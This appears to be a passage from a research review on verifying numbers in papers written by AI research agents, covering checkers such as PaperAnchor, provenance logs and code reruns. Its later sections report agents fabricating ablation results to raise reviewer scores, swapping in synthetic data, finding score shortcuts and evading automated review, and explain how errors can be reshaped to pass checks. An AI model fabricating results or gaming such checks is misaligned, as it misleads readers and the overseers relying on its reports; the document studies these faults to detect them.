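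One paper reported a new method's error as 0.045, but the matching entry, 0.0453, was the standard deviation of a different run. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the proposed method's. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the matching entry was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds.

The last example shows why the count of 47 needs care. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the final digits of numbers to make them certainly wrong, 88% still matched some entry in the files. An invented number would therefore often match by chance and be counted as misattributed. The original matches are better evidence, because most were with closely related quantities, such as the baseline's score or a single run's result reported as an average, and only a few were with unrelated lines. Misattribution is probably the main fault in these papers, but its exact share is uncertain.

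The other six numbers had no match that could support them. Some seem to come from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and not saved them. The files can't show whether any of the six were invented.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) traced similar errors in papers by AI Scientist-v2, an older research agent. One paper reported a score of 25.39 for a solution that had scored 22.79. The higher figure came from a side experiment that tested the solution with one component removed. The model writing the paper had summaries of every stage of the project and used a score from the wrong stage. The same thing happened in three more papers. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but in one of the four papers the reported score was worse than the true one, which suggests that confusion was also a cause.

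A check that only searches the files for a reported value misses most wrong numbers, because those values usually appear somewhere in the files. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, this check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample.

### Matching a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether a matching entry describes the right result. It is an ordinary program with no language model, so it always produces the same output for the same files.

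The checker first collects numbers from the paper and the words around them. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column heading and caption. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. It then lists every number in the files that the agent's programs wrote, with its label, such as a column heading or field name. It ignores the agent's notes and code, because a number there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

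Next, the checker looks for entries that round to the printed value. An entry of 0.87487 matches a printed 0.8749, and 0.0804 matches 8.04%.

Each match then gets a context score, which measures how many words the number's surroundings share with the entry's label:

score = shared words / √(words in either × words around the number).

Suppose ten different words surround the number and five appear in the label. If three words appear in both lists, the lists contain 12 different words in total, and the score is 3/√(12 × 10), or 0.27. If only one word appears in both, the score is 1/√(14 × 10), or 0.08. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

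Finally, the checker tests whether a wrong number would match the files equally well. It replaces the printed value with ten nearby decoys and scores each in the same way. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The printed value must score better than all ten. It may fail if the files hold a dense grid of similar results with nearly identical labels, because the paper's wording can't identify a single entry.

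The checker labels a number certified if it passes both tests, unattributed if its value is in the files but it fails either test, and untraced if the checker finds no usable match.

Two numbers from the study show the difference this makes. One paper reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better match was labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". Its context score was 0.38 and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for a method that processed raw sensor data. That value matched 24 entries, so a simple search would have accepted it. The best match was a configuration setting with a context score of 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. Human annotators agreed with both decisions.

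The context score provides most of the protection against misattribution. It was just as precise without the decoys on the numbers that people had labelled. The decoys protect against coincidental matches. With them, the checker certified 1.3% of deliberately altered numbers, down from 18.9% without them.

### What certification is worth

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and annotators judged 78 of those traceable, a precision of 92%. Given the sample size, the true precision probably lies between 84% and 97%. On papers set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. The annotators were members of the research team, but they did not see the checker's verdicts. When one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the true precision may be slightly lower.

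Recall is much weaker. After correction for the sampling, the checker certifies only about a third of the traceable numbers and about 23% of all results. In a paper with 60 numbers, it would certify about 14. If tracing each number by hand takes ten minutes, that saves a little over two hours.

Annotators judged 80 of the 126 results that the checker did not certify to be traceable, so treating all 126 as errors would have been wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. Some results failed certification because a sentence reported several numbers at once, which diluted the word overlap, and others because a vaguely labelled log line outscored the correct entry.

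Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the checker with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the paper's text and the three best-matching entries for each number. The model recognised about 95% of the traceable numbers. It also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Because the model accepted about twice as many numbers overall, a number it accepted was nearly as likely to be traceable (about 89%, compared with 92% for the checker).

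The two methods work well together. On 129 numbers not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

A model's verdict on a whole paper is less dependable. In the benchmark, the second judge passed twice as many submissions as the first. Each judge gave almost the same answers when it graded a submission again, so the gap between them reflects a difference in standards rather than chance.

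Whole-paper judges may also miss wrong numbers outside the main results. Only two or three of the official judge's criteria for each submission concerned traceable numbers. The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers nearly as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's, yet the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in the Claude papers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 76% for GPT-6-Astra. One explanation is that Claude reported its main results correctly and was careless with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they have not labelled enough of Claude's numbers to test it.

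They also argue that the gap reflects how traceable each agent's numbers are, not how easy its files are to read, because the checker's recall in the labelled sample was about 50% both for GPT-5.6-Sol and for the other agents combined. But with 50% recall, the checker could certify only about half of an agent's numbers even if all of them were traceable. The 76% figure therefore suggests that the OpenAI agents also labelled their files in ways that suited the checker.

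### Attaching a calculation to every number

If the agent writing a sentence states which result the sentence refers to, the checker doesn't have to search for the result and guess. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) presents a tool that requires a writing agent to attach a "recipe" to each number it adds or changes. A recipe is a few lines of Python that calculate the number from the raw data, with a one-line description of the calculation. The tool reruns the recipes after every edit.

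In the invented honesty test, the recipe might open the results file, count 62 answers marked as deceptive and divide by 150. The result is 41.33%, so a printed 41.6% fails the check. The agent immediately receives a message with the line, the printed number and the recipe's value, along with instructions to confirm first that the recipe calculates what the sentence claims, and then to correct the number, not the recipe.

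A number must satisfy three rules:

1. The recipe's result must round to the printed number.
2. The recipe must read at least one data file from outside the paper's folder. Every file it reads must have been there, unchanged, since before the writing session, and none can be a prose note. An agent therefore can't create a data file while writing and then cite it.
3. The recipe can't contain the printed number or do its own rounding.

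A number with no recipe also fails the check, unless it is a whole number below ten. The check uses no language model. It took less than a second on five of the eight papers that Nguyen and Bagci timed, and about 80 seconds on the slowest.

The check is quick because it recalculates results from saved data without repeating the experiment. If the research agent had filled the results file with mock data before it began to write, a recipe could read that file and still satisfy all three rules.

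### Errors caught and missed

Nguyen and Bagci tested the recipes on papers that agents had revised using the data from ten real research projects. They randomly sampled 300 of the 1,192 numbers that the agents had added or changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each audited the sample. People then recalculated 122 of the numbers, including every one that both models had called wrong or had disagreed about, and found 16 errors. Most were small slips, such as printing a difference of 48 trials out of 200 as 48 percentage points instead of 24.

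| Check | Errors caught, of 16 | Correct numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of stored values | 3 | 8 |
| Sonnet audit, listing errors only | 4 | 0 |
| Opus audit, adjusted threshold | 12 | 10 |
| PaperAnchor | 14 | 27 |
| PaperAnchor and Opus audit together | 16 | 31 |

The lookup did badly because the agents had calculated new results that nobody had stored. It flagged many of those as errors, and it accepted wrong numbers that happened to be close to a stored value.

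The 122 numbers included a large share of suspicious ones, so the last column does not give ordinary false-alarm rates. In the random sample, PaperAnchor flagged 24 of the 193 numbers that both models judged correct (12%) and 12 of the 13 that both judged wrong. Because errors were rare, two-thirds of these 36 flags were false alarms. Many of the false alarms would be easy to resolve, since in 14 of the 24 cases the agent had supplied no working recipe or had used a prose note as its source.

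The Opus audit nearly matched PaperAnchor and raised fewer false alarms, but Nguyen and Bagci chose its threshold after seeing the results. Under a simpler rule that flagged any number Opus rated at least 50% likely to be wrong, the audit caught nine errors and raised three false alarms. It also requires a full model run for each draft, so it is more practical as an occasional check than after every edit.

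In both errors that PaperAnchor missed, the recipe correctly calculated a similar quantity instead of the one the sentence meant. One recipe counted 14 data series, but the sentence meant the 12 distinct series, excluding two that were variants of others. In the honesty test, an agent that confuses the current model with an earlier version could likewise write a recipe that opens the earlier version's results, and the wrong deception rate would pass the check.

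PaperAnchor therefore makes misattribution easier to find but doesn't rule it out. The recipe names the file it uses and describes the calculation, so a second person can compare both with the sentence. That person should work out the expected calculation before reading the recipe. In an earlier audit, model auditors could see the recipes, and a repeat audit without the recipes disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors reported. In about ten of those 17 cases, the first auditor had followed a recipe for the wrong quantity and concluded that the paper was wrong.

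### Why the check has to run automatically

Many AI writing systems have a language model review each draft, and keep a revision only if the review score doesn't fall. Nguyen and Bagci tested whether that score could be used to detect wrong numbers. They changed five numbers in the text of each of 60 recent papers so that the numbers contradicted the rest of the paper. Three Claude models of different sizes then reviewed the altered papers.

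More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100. Two reviews of the same unaltered paper differed by 2.0 to 4.8 points, so the writing agent can learn almost nothing from a drop that small.

Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the reviewers noticed the errors without marking the papers down for them. That may be true of many reviews, but their count includes reviews that mentioned a wrong number only in the summary, where a reviewer could have copied it without noticing the error.

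The researchers then tested where in the writing process a check should run. They planted 138 errors, up to six per draft, in 24 drafts whose tagged numbers had all matched their recipes. Most of the errors made the draft's own method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised every draft once in response to a review, under seven different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Steps taken by the writing agent |
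|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Check available if the agent chooses to run it | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Some edits refused at random, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Opus audit after the session | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits that fail the check | 0 | 19.9 |
| Numbers filled in from the recipes | 0 | 7.8 |

Making the check available had almost no effect, even though the agent had the same rules and program as in the automatic versions. Random refusals, which tested whether any interruption would make the agent look more carefully, helped only slightly. Automatic messages removed all the errors with little extra work. Refusing bad edits outright worked no better and took over twice as many steps.

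With the optional check, Claude Haiku 5.5 left 0.83 errors per paper and Claude Opus 5.5 left none, though both took at least five times as many steps as Sonnet. Nguyen and Bagci did not test those two models without any check, so the models' thoroughness may explain why their error counts differed from Sonnet's. With automatic messages, neither model left any errors.

In another test, a note from the "lead author" told Sonnet to keep every result for the paper's own method at least as favourable as in the draft. With automatic messages, Sonnet still corrected all 96 flattering errors and did not alter any recipe to make a wrong number pass. With the optional check, it corrected 53.

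The zeros in the table come from a favourable test, because every planted error contradicted a recipe that worked. When an agent makes its own mistake, the recipe may contain it too, as happened with two of the 16 errors above. The experiment shows that agents act on a correct value when the tool sends it to them, but not that their papers would be free of wrong numbers.

Requiring recipes also led the agents to add fewer new numbers in response to the review. They added 10 to 13 per paper with the rule, compared with about 31 without it. That leaves less to check, but the rule might also discourage useful breakdowns, such as deception rates for separate kinds of prompt.

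*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) builds the recipes into a system of 30 agents that writes whole papers. Two people checked 618 numbers in five finished papers, two written by this system and three by a single agent working without it. They found only one error, among the 358 numbers in the single-agent papers. The single agent made so few errors without the recipes that the comparison can't show whether they helped.

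The more common fault was a claim broader than the experiment. One paper by the 30-agent system stated that mislabelled data lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one such classifier, logistic regression. A recipe can't reveal this kind of fault, because the number is correct. On the two tasks that both systems attempted, each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, mostly of this type, though the larger system generated about 90 times as much text.

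### Keeping a record from the start

Other systems record where each number comes from while the agent works. An early example is data-to-paper, which Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024) describe in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*. A reader can click on a number in the results section and follow links to the table, the output file behind it and the lines of code that produced the file. If the agent needs a derived figure, such as a percentage calculated from two counts, it writes the formula and the program does the arithmetic.

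These links show how the system calculated a number but not whether the analysis made sense. About 10–20% of the papers that data-to-paper wrote on simple tasks had fundamental errors. Ifargan and colleagues produced those papers before adding the links, but the links would not have prevented the faults the team describes, such as a conclusion that went beyond a correct analysis.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) stores every value from the experiments in a registry, organized by experimental condition. The writing agent can read the registry but not change it. If a number in the abstract or results doesn't match an entry for the right condition, the system rejects the draft. Matching by condition should catch some errors that searching for the number alone would miss, such as reporting the baseline's score for the new method.

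In a test on ten topics, turning off this verification raised the number of papers that reached the acceptance score from three to five. Three of those five contained values that appeared in no record. Verification therefore stopped some false results, but it also passed a paper that compared eight ways of testing a model and reported exactly zero bias for all of them. The experiment had failed to distinguish between the eight, but the zeros were its real outputs, so they matched the registry.

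ScientistOne has its writing agent cite a line of the experiment log for each number. Meng and colleagues report that 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) matched the cited line. But they counted any value within 5% as a match, which is too loose to catch many of the errors in this field. A printed 41.6% would match a log entry of 41.3%, and a printed 84.8% would match an entry of 81.8%. The test also doesn't check whether the cited line describes the right experiment, so, like PaperAnchor, it can pass a misattributed number.

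Readers also need to see which numbers have passed a check. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that only the software displaying the text, and not the model that wrote it, be able to mark a number as verified. The software would do so only after checking the number against the data, and would treat every other number as unverified.

A fuller record would cover the experiment as well as the calculation. *Paper Pilot* (2026) proposes linking each reported number to the code version, a digital fingerprint of the data, the random seed, the software environment, the logs and the outputs. If the record also included the model version, it could show whether the 41.6% came from the current model or an earlier one. *Paper Pilot* defines these fields but does not yet include software to record and check them.

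*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a log that agents can add to but not edit. If an agent dropped a result or revised a claim, the log would still show the change. Unlike instructions for reproducing a single published number, this could help expose selective reporting. The proposal includes a checker to compare a paper's numbers with the experiment logs, but according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues it exists only as a design.

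## What do logs and reruns of the code add?

A number can be misleading even if it comes from the right run. The run may have used a poor metric or leaked test data, or it may have been the best of many. Many of these faults are visible in the logs and code but seldom in the paper. Rerunning the code is of limited help, because it usually repeats the same mistake, and a different result is often due to chance.

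### What a traceable number can hide

Suppose a monitor classifies 100 deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts with 91% accuracy. A checker might trace that figure to the correct line of the log, but accuracy is a poor metric here because a monitor that called every transcript honest would score 90.9%. The checker could use the saved verdicts to count how many deceptive transcripts the monitor caught.

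Data leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training, which makes a system look better than it is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a paper in which an AI reviewer suspected leakage in a program that predicts interactions between proteins. An expert confirmed it in the code, which used the test data to generate extra interactions and added them to the training data. The expert also found that the researchers had chosen their model by its test score. The manuscript did not disclose the leakage.

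Tracing a number doesn't expose selective reporting either. If an agent tries 50 alert thresholds on the same test transcripts and reports the best score, the other 49 scores appear only in the log.

### Four faults in two research agents

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics and picking the best result after the fact. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the agents could not have memorised the answers. Each experiment isolated one fault.

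To test benchmark choice, researchers told each agent to pick four of 20 datasets, listed under random names with the best previous score for each. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. AI Scientist-v2 preferred easy datasets. Datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47% of its choices when it could see the previous scores and 18% when it couldn't.

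The leakage test flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an agent that used the data properly could not score much above 80% or 70%. Neither agent trained on the test data, but four of AI Scientist-v2's 20 runs reported scores of 97% to 100% because the agent had replaced the supplied data with a smaller or synthetic set. Its papers did not always disclose the replacement.

The agents had two equally valid accuracy scores to choose from, and noise in the test data lowered one more than the other. Neither agent consistently chose the higher score. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based score whenever the instructions listed it first, even when it was lower.

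In the last experiment, Luo and colleagues gave each agent's selection program five finished projects. They swapped the test scores so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. After the swap, AI Scientist-v2 picked that project 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

Luo and colleagues then measured how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The agents had rarely or never leaked data or misused metrics, so the researchers planted those faults by hand. For leakage, they edited the code to put test data in the training set and changed the logs to match.

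| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Recall, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Best result picked afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

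With the paper alone, the model did about as well as chance. The experiment's design explains part of the improvement with logs and code. For leakage, Luo and colleagues describe changing the code and logs but not the paper, so the paper may have contained no evidence of the problem. They also supplied logs and code together, so the experiment can't separate their contributions.

The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If 50 of 1,000 projects had a fault, a check with these overall rates would catch 39 of them but also flag 285 sound projects, so only 12% of the flagged projects would have a fault. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to look for mismatches between reports and code in 96 projects by research agents. The adapted method caught all 28 projects with a mismatch, but its scores imply that it flagged 94 of the 96. The paper's own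 tool, ReAgent, lists each claim and then looks for the code behind it. By reading the code, it found 23 of the 28 and raised 16 false alarms.

### Do any venues require logs and code?

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated paper. A few venues now ask for something similar. AFA's *Call for Papers*, for a special session at the American Finance Association's 2027 meeting, requires authors to submit all their conversations with AI systems. AutoResearch 2026's *Workshop on End-to-End Autonomous Scientific Research with Robot and AI Scientists*, a workshop proposal for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, comes closest to the recommendation. It would require logs, code and prompts for AI-led papers, but the organisers wrote it before knowing whether NeurIPS would accept the workshop.

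Other venues require less. The *Call For Papers* for CAISc 2026, a conference with AI authors, requires checklists on the AI's role, human involvement and reproducibility. ACM CAIS, a conference on AI agents, makes its *Artifact Evaluation* optional. The STAI-X 2026 conference, however, made a code check a condition of publication, as Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) describe in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*.

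A log is useful only if an auditor can find the relevant part. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors looked for false claims in the records of three research systems. They did best with DiscoveryAgent, which keeps structured records of where its results come from. With the other two, even a strong auditor missed errors when the evidence was hard to locate.

### Rerunning interpretability experiments

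Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of alignment research that tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal parts and calculations. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent to check such work. It checks whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree (coherence), whether the code runs and a fresh agent can obtain the same results without seeing the report (reproducibility), and whether the finding holds for at least one new model or new example (generalizability).

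Bai and colleagues applied MechEvalAgent to 30 research outputs: ten agent-run replications of published work, ten agent-run studies of open questions, and ten code repositories written by people. Human judges used the same checklists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these (77%) and reported 51 more. It agreed with the judges on over 80% of checklist items. When it had no access to the code, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45%.

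The judges were three of the paper's authors, so they had an interest in the tool's success. Only one of them judged each output, and they also rated the tool's explanations, at over 4.7 out of 5. The count of 51 is uncertain because averages elsewhere in the paper imply about 137 extra issues. Some of the fall to 45% was predictable, since the restricted versions could not run anything but still had to judge whether results were reproducible, and they tended to answer "fail".

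In one case, a rerun revealed a discrepancy that the human judge had missed. A research agent had looked for the parts of a model that complete acronyms, and used a correlation to measure how well those parts accounted for the model's output. It reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in its rerun. The difference of about 9% exceeded the tool's 5% tolerance and appeared in all three of its evaluations. The code showed that the research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, whereas MechEvalAgent had followed the written instructions and used the full dataset.

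The gap between 0.66 and 0.72 proves little by itself. If the 20 examples were independent, a correlation of 0.66 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. The fault was that the agent used a subset without disclosing it. Rerunning the agent's code would probably have produced 0.66 again, because it would have used the same 20 examples. MechEvalAgent exposed the problem by working from the instructions instead of rerunning the code.

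The judges caught some faults that the tool missed, including a misattribution in a study of how models handle several languages. An agent reported an average effect of +0.13 across a whole task, but a judge noticed that the figure came from the translation part alone.

Shen and colleagues found further evidence that a successful rerun is not enough. Of their 96 projects, 33 reproduced the reported scores, but eight of those had code that did not match the report. A rerun alone would have passed all eight, whereas ReAgent flagged seven of them by reading the code. Across all 96 projects, the most common mismatches were methods that differed from their descriptions (ten cases) and leaked test data or labels (seven).

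### When does a rerun contradict a result?

Suppose a paper reports that a model deceived its user on 42% of 150 prompts, and a rerun with 150 fresh prompts gives 48%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 4.0 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(4.0² + 4.0²), or about 5.7 points. Two accurately reported runs of the same experiment would therefore differ by at least 6 points nearly a third of the time.

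By the usual 5% standard, the gap would have to exceed about 11 points to contradict the original result. A 6-point gap doesn't confirm that result either, because it is compatible with a true difference from 5 points in one direction to 17 in the other. Each run would need about 520 prompts for a 6-point gap to just reach the 5% standard.

The original result's own 95% margin, here 42% plus or minus 7.9 points, is too narrow for judging a rerun. About one in six reruns of an honestly reported result would fall outside it, because the rerun is also subject to chance.

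The expected gap is smaller if the checker reuses the prompts, since only the model's answers can vary. Suppose the model always deceives on 40 of the prompts, never on 64, and half the time on the other 46. It will still average 63 deceptive answers, or 42%, but the standard error of the gap between two runs falls to 3.2 points. A gap of at least 6 points would occur about 8% of the time.

| What the checker repeats | What can vary by chance | Standard error of the gap |
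|---|---|---|
| The count of saved verdicts | Nothing | 0 |
| The same 150 prompts | The model's answers | 0 to 5.7 points, depending on how consistent they are |
| The test with 150 fresh prompts | The prompts and the answers | About 5.7 points |

These figures assume that the grader is consistent. If the grader is a language model that sometimes gives the same answer different verdicts, the gap between runs will vary more. A recount of saved verdicts should match exactly, so even a difference of one answer needs an explanation.

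Reruns are a weak test for selective reporting. In the earlier example, a model deceived its user 35% of the time and an agent reported the highest of 20 results, about 42%. One fresh run of 150 prompts would differ significantly from that figure at the 5% level only about one time in five. Even with 2,000 prompts in the rerun, the chance would be only about one in three, because the original result came from only 150. A complete log would show all 20 runs.

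### Cost, failed runs and missing models

MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes on an agent's project and about an hour on a human-written repository. The human judges averaged 2.2 hours. These experiments were mostly small, and reruns of larger ones often exceed the checker's budget.

At STAI-X, agents checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Time or computing limits restricted about half of the checks. The code produced no output for 85 of the results, but the agents judged that 68 of those failures required nothing from the authors, who might, for example, have already disclosed that they could share only part of their data. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that a result is false. Three of the 48 successful runs still revealed a problem that needed an explanation or repair.

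After human review, the conference raised 20 issues in ten papers with their authors, and 14 of the issues involved missing code. It eventually closed all 20, but in six cases the agent had only confirmed that the authors had supplied the missing code and had not fully reproduced the result.

The audits varied from run to run. When Dong and colleagues ran the same audit three times on 39 results, the agent flagged 22, 25 and 21 of them as needing action from the authors. Auditing a paper took a median of 40 minutes and processed about 25 million tokens on average. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives a figure of 60,000 submissions to ICLR 2027. At 40 minutes each, auditing them would take about 40,000 hours of agent time, before any human review.

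Authors' instructions can also unintentionally keep an audit from reaching a faulty step. For one table, the authors' checklist for the STAI-X agents said to assemble the numbers from saved results, and all three audits with that checklist did only that. One audit without it went back to the code that generated the data and found a different threshold from the one in the paper.

A larger effort had similar trouble. Volunteers used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of them, according to Plushcap. Dong and colleagues describe one case in which the rerun had compared running times in different units, so the organisers withdrew a claim that the paper was wrong.

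Missing files can make a rerun impossible. Shen and colleagues had to exclude 92 of their initial 188 projects, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable. In one of the projects they kept, an image-quality score came out at 30.66 instead of 32.24. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, so the full experiment could not run. ReAgent recorded the result as "blocked" instead of "mismatched", a useful distinction because the lower score gave no evidence about whether the original score was reported honestly.

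Closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company that runs them, can become unavailable. After Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Luo and colleagues had to replace it in AI Scientist-v2 with a different company's model. A company can also update a model without changing its name, so a rerun of an honesty test might give a different result because the model has changed. If the laboratory has kept the original answers, a checker can still recount and regrade them after the model is no longer available.

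## Could AI-written research learn to pass the checks while staying wrong?

It could, even if no agent intended it. When people use a check to decide which behaviour to reward, which drafts to revise or which papers to keep, they favour work that passes, including work with errors the check can't detect. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to reward. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In 2025 a writing agent invented experiments to satisfy an automated reviewer, and its score went up. In 2026 newer agents with access to the real data corrected their numbers even when told to protect their results. There is little direct evidence about the harder case of agents trained to pass integrity checks.

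### What happens to the errors a check can't see

A check can shape research in three ways. Developers can reward a model during training when its papers pass, which affects every paper it writes afterwards. An agent can revise a single paper until it passes. Or people can keep only the drafts that pass, which changes the mix of papers readers see but teaches the agent nothing.

Suppose an agent's papers contain 1,000 claims. A check can detect errors in 100 of them, and another 20 have errors it can't detect. If the agent corrects everything the check flags, only those 20 claims (2%) are still wrong. But the agent can also change a flagged claim so that it passes while still being wrong. An author might do this innocently, for example by recalculating a p-value from a mistyped t-value. If the agent does this to 30 of the flagged claims and corrects the rest, 50 claims (5%) are still wrong.

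| What the agent does with the 100 visible errors | Errors the check finds afterwards | Errors it can't see | Claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 12% |
| Corrects all of them | 0 | 20 | 2% |
| Corrects 70 and reshapes 30 | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| Reshapes all of them | 0 | 120 | 12% |

The check finds nothing in the last three cases, so a reader can't use it to tell them apart. Revision still helped in the 5% case, where it more than halved the number of errors. But readers no longer get any warning, because the check caught 100 of the 120 errors before revision and catches none of the 50 afterwards.

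Discarding drafts that fail a check makes errors the check can't detect more common among the drafts people read, especially when the task is hard, even though it creates no new errors. Suppose 5% of drafts contain such an error. On an easy task, where 80% of drafts are sound and 15% fail, about 6% of the drafts that pass are wrong. On a hard task, where only 5% are sound and 90% fail, half of those that pass are wrong. A laboratory that keeps requesting drafts until one passes will eventually get one even on the hard task, after ten attempts on average, but it has a 50% chance of being wrong.

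### Revising until a reviewer is satisfied

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes an agent that takes a published machine-learning paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes up the result. Automated reviewers comment on the draft, and the writing agent revises it. Reviewers sometimes complained that the paper lacked thorough ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The writing agent often fabricated some, and the review score rose. The reviewers saw only the paper, so they could not tell that nobody had run the experiments.

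An explicit order not to invent data or results wasn't enough to stop the agent from doing so. A well-organised summary of the experiments the system had actually run helped more. Even with both, some finished papers described minor experiments that never took place. Miyai and colleagues don't report how often the agent invented results, and their coding agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. Their report therefore shows that a revision loop can reward fabrication, but not how often current loops do.

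Nguyen and Bagci looked for similar effects with newer models and found much less to worry about. In their tests of PaperAnchor, which reruns a short calculation for each number, no writing agent altered a calculation to fit a wrong number, even when told to protect its results. They also tested reviewer pressure alone. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised papers about ten real projects for four rounds, each time keeping the draft the reviewer scored highest out of three. For comparison, the same models made general revisions and kept a draft at random. The share of wrong numbers stayed small and did not rise consistently under the reviewer, and for Haiku it was lower than in the comparison group. The reviewed papers contained more wrong numbers in total because the agents had added more numbers.

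The difference may be partly due to what each agent could do when a reviewer asked for more. Nguyen and Bagci's agents had the raw data and could calculate a new breakdown. Jr. AI Scientist had finished its experiments before it began writing, so its only honest response to a request for another experiment was to decline. The models also came from different generations, and the two studies can't show which difference mattered more. A laboratory could still make a dishonest response less likely by letting its writing agent request a new experiment or state in the paper that the evidence is missing.

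Nguyen and Bagci point out that their instruction to protect the results was a single sentence in a prompt. They expect a writer trained or rewarded to keep a result to be a harder test. Deliberate evasion is an even harder test. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) told agents to evade an automated review and found that repeated feedback raised the share of exploits the review missed.

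### Keeping the highest-scoring draft

Miyai and colleagues generated 18 papers, six based on each of three published papers. An author who knew the original work well read the drafts, results and code, and picked the best draft from each group of six. In one group, the chosen draft scored 6 out of 10 with an automated reviewer that used only the text, while two rejected drafts scored 6.25 and 6.50. The higher-scoring drafts contained more false numbers and claims, so choosing by score would have kept a worse paper, though this is one case with a handful of drafts.

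Picking drafts by their review score also inflates that score. In Nguyen and Bagci's reviewer test, the Haiku agent's papers gained about 6 points out of 100 inside the loop, but fresh reviews of the first and last drafts found no reliable gain. The reviews were so noisy that the highest score among three equally good drafts would be roughly 3 points too high by chance alone.

### Agents that do alignment research

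Anthropic has given alignment research to agents under similar conditions, with a score to raise and safeguards against cheating. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a much weaker one as its teacher. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. After five more days, the agents had closed 97% of it.

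Their best method also worked on new tasks, closing 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic thinks this may reflect the limits of an early trial, but notes that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. A method that relies on these peculiarities can have an accurately reported score and still mislead readers about how useful it is. Some agents also found shortcuts that raised the score without solving the problem, and Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

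In the later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery, in other models. For every fault, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Human researchers had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal for each. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with an average of 20% for the human proposals. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and refine their ideas. Luck probably also raised the agents' winning scores, since each was the highest of about 150, so the results on the unseen benchmark are better evidence.

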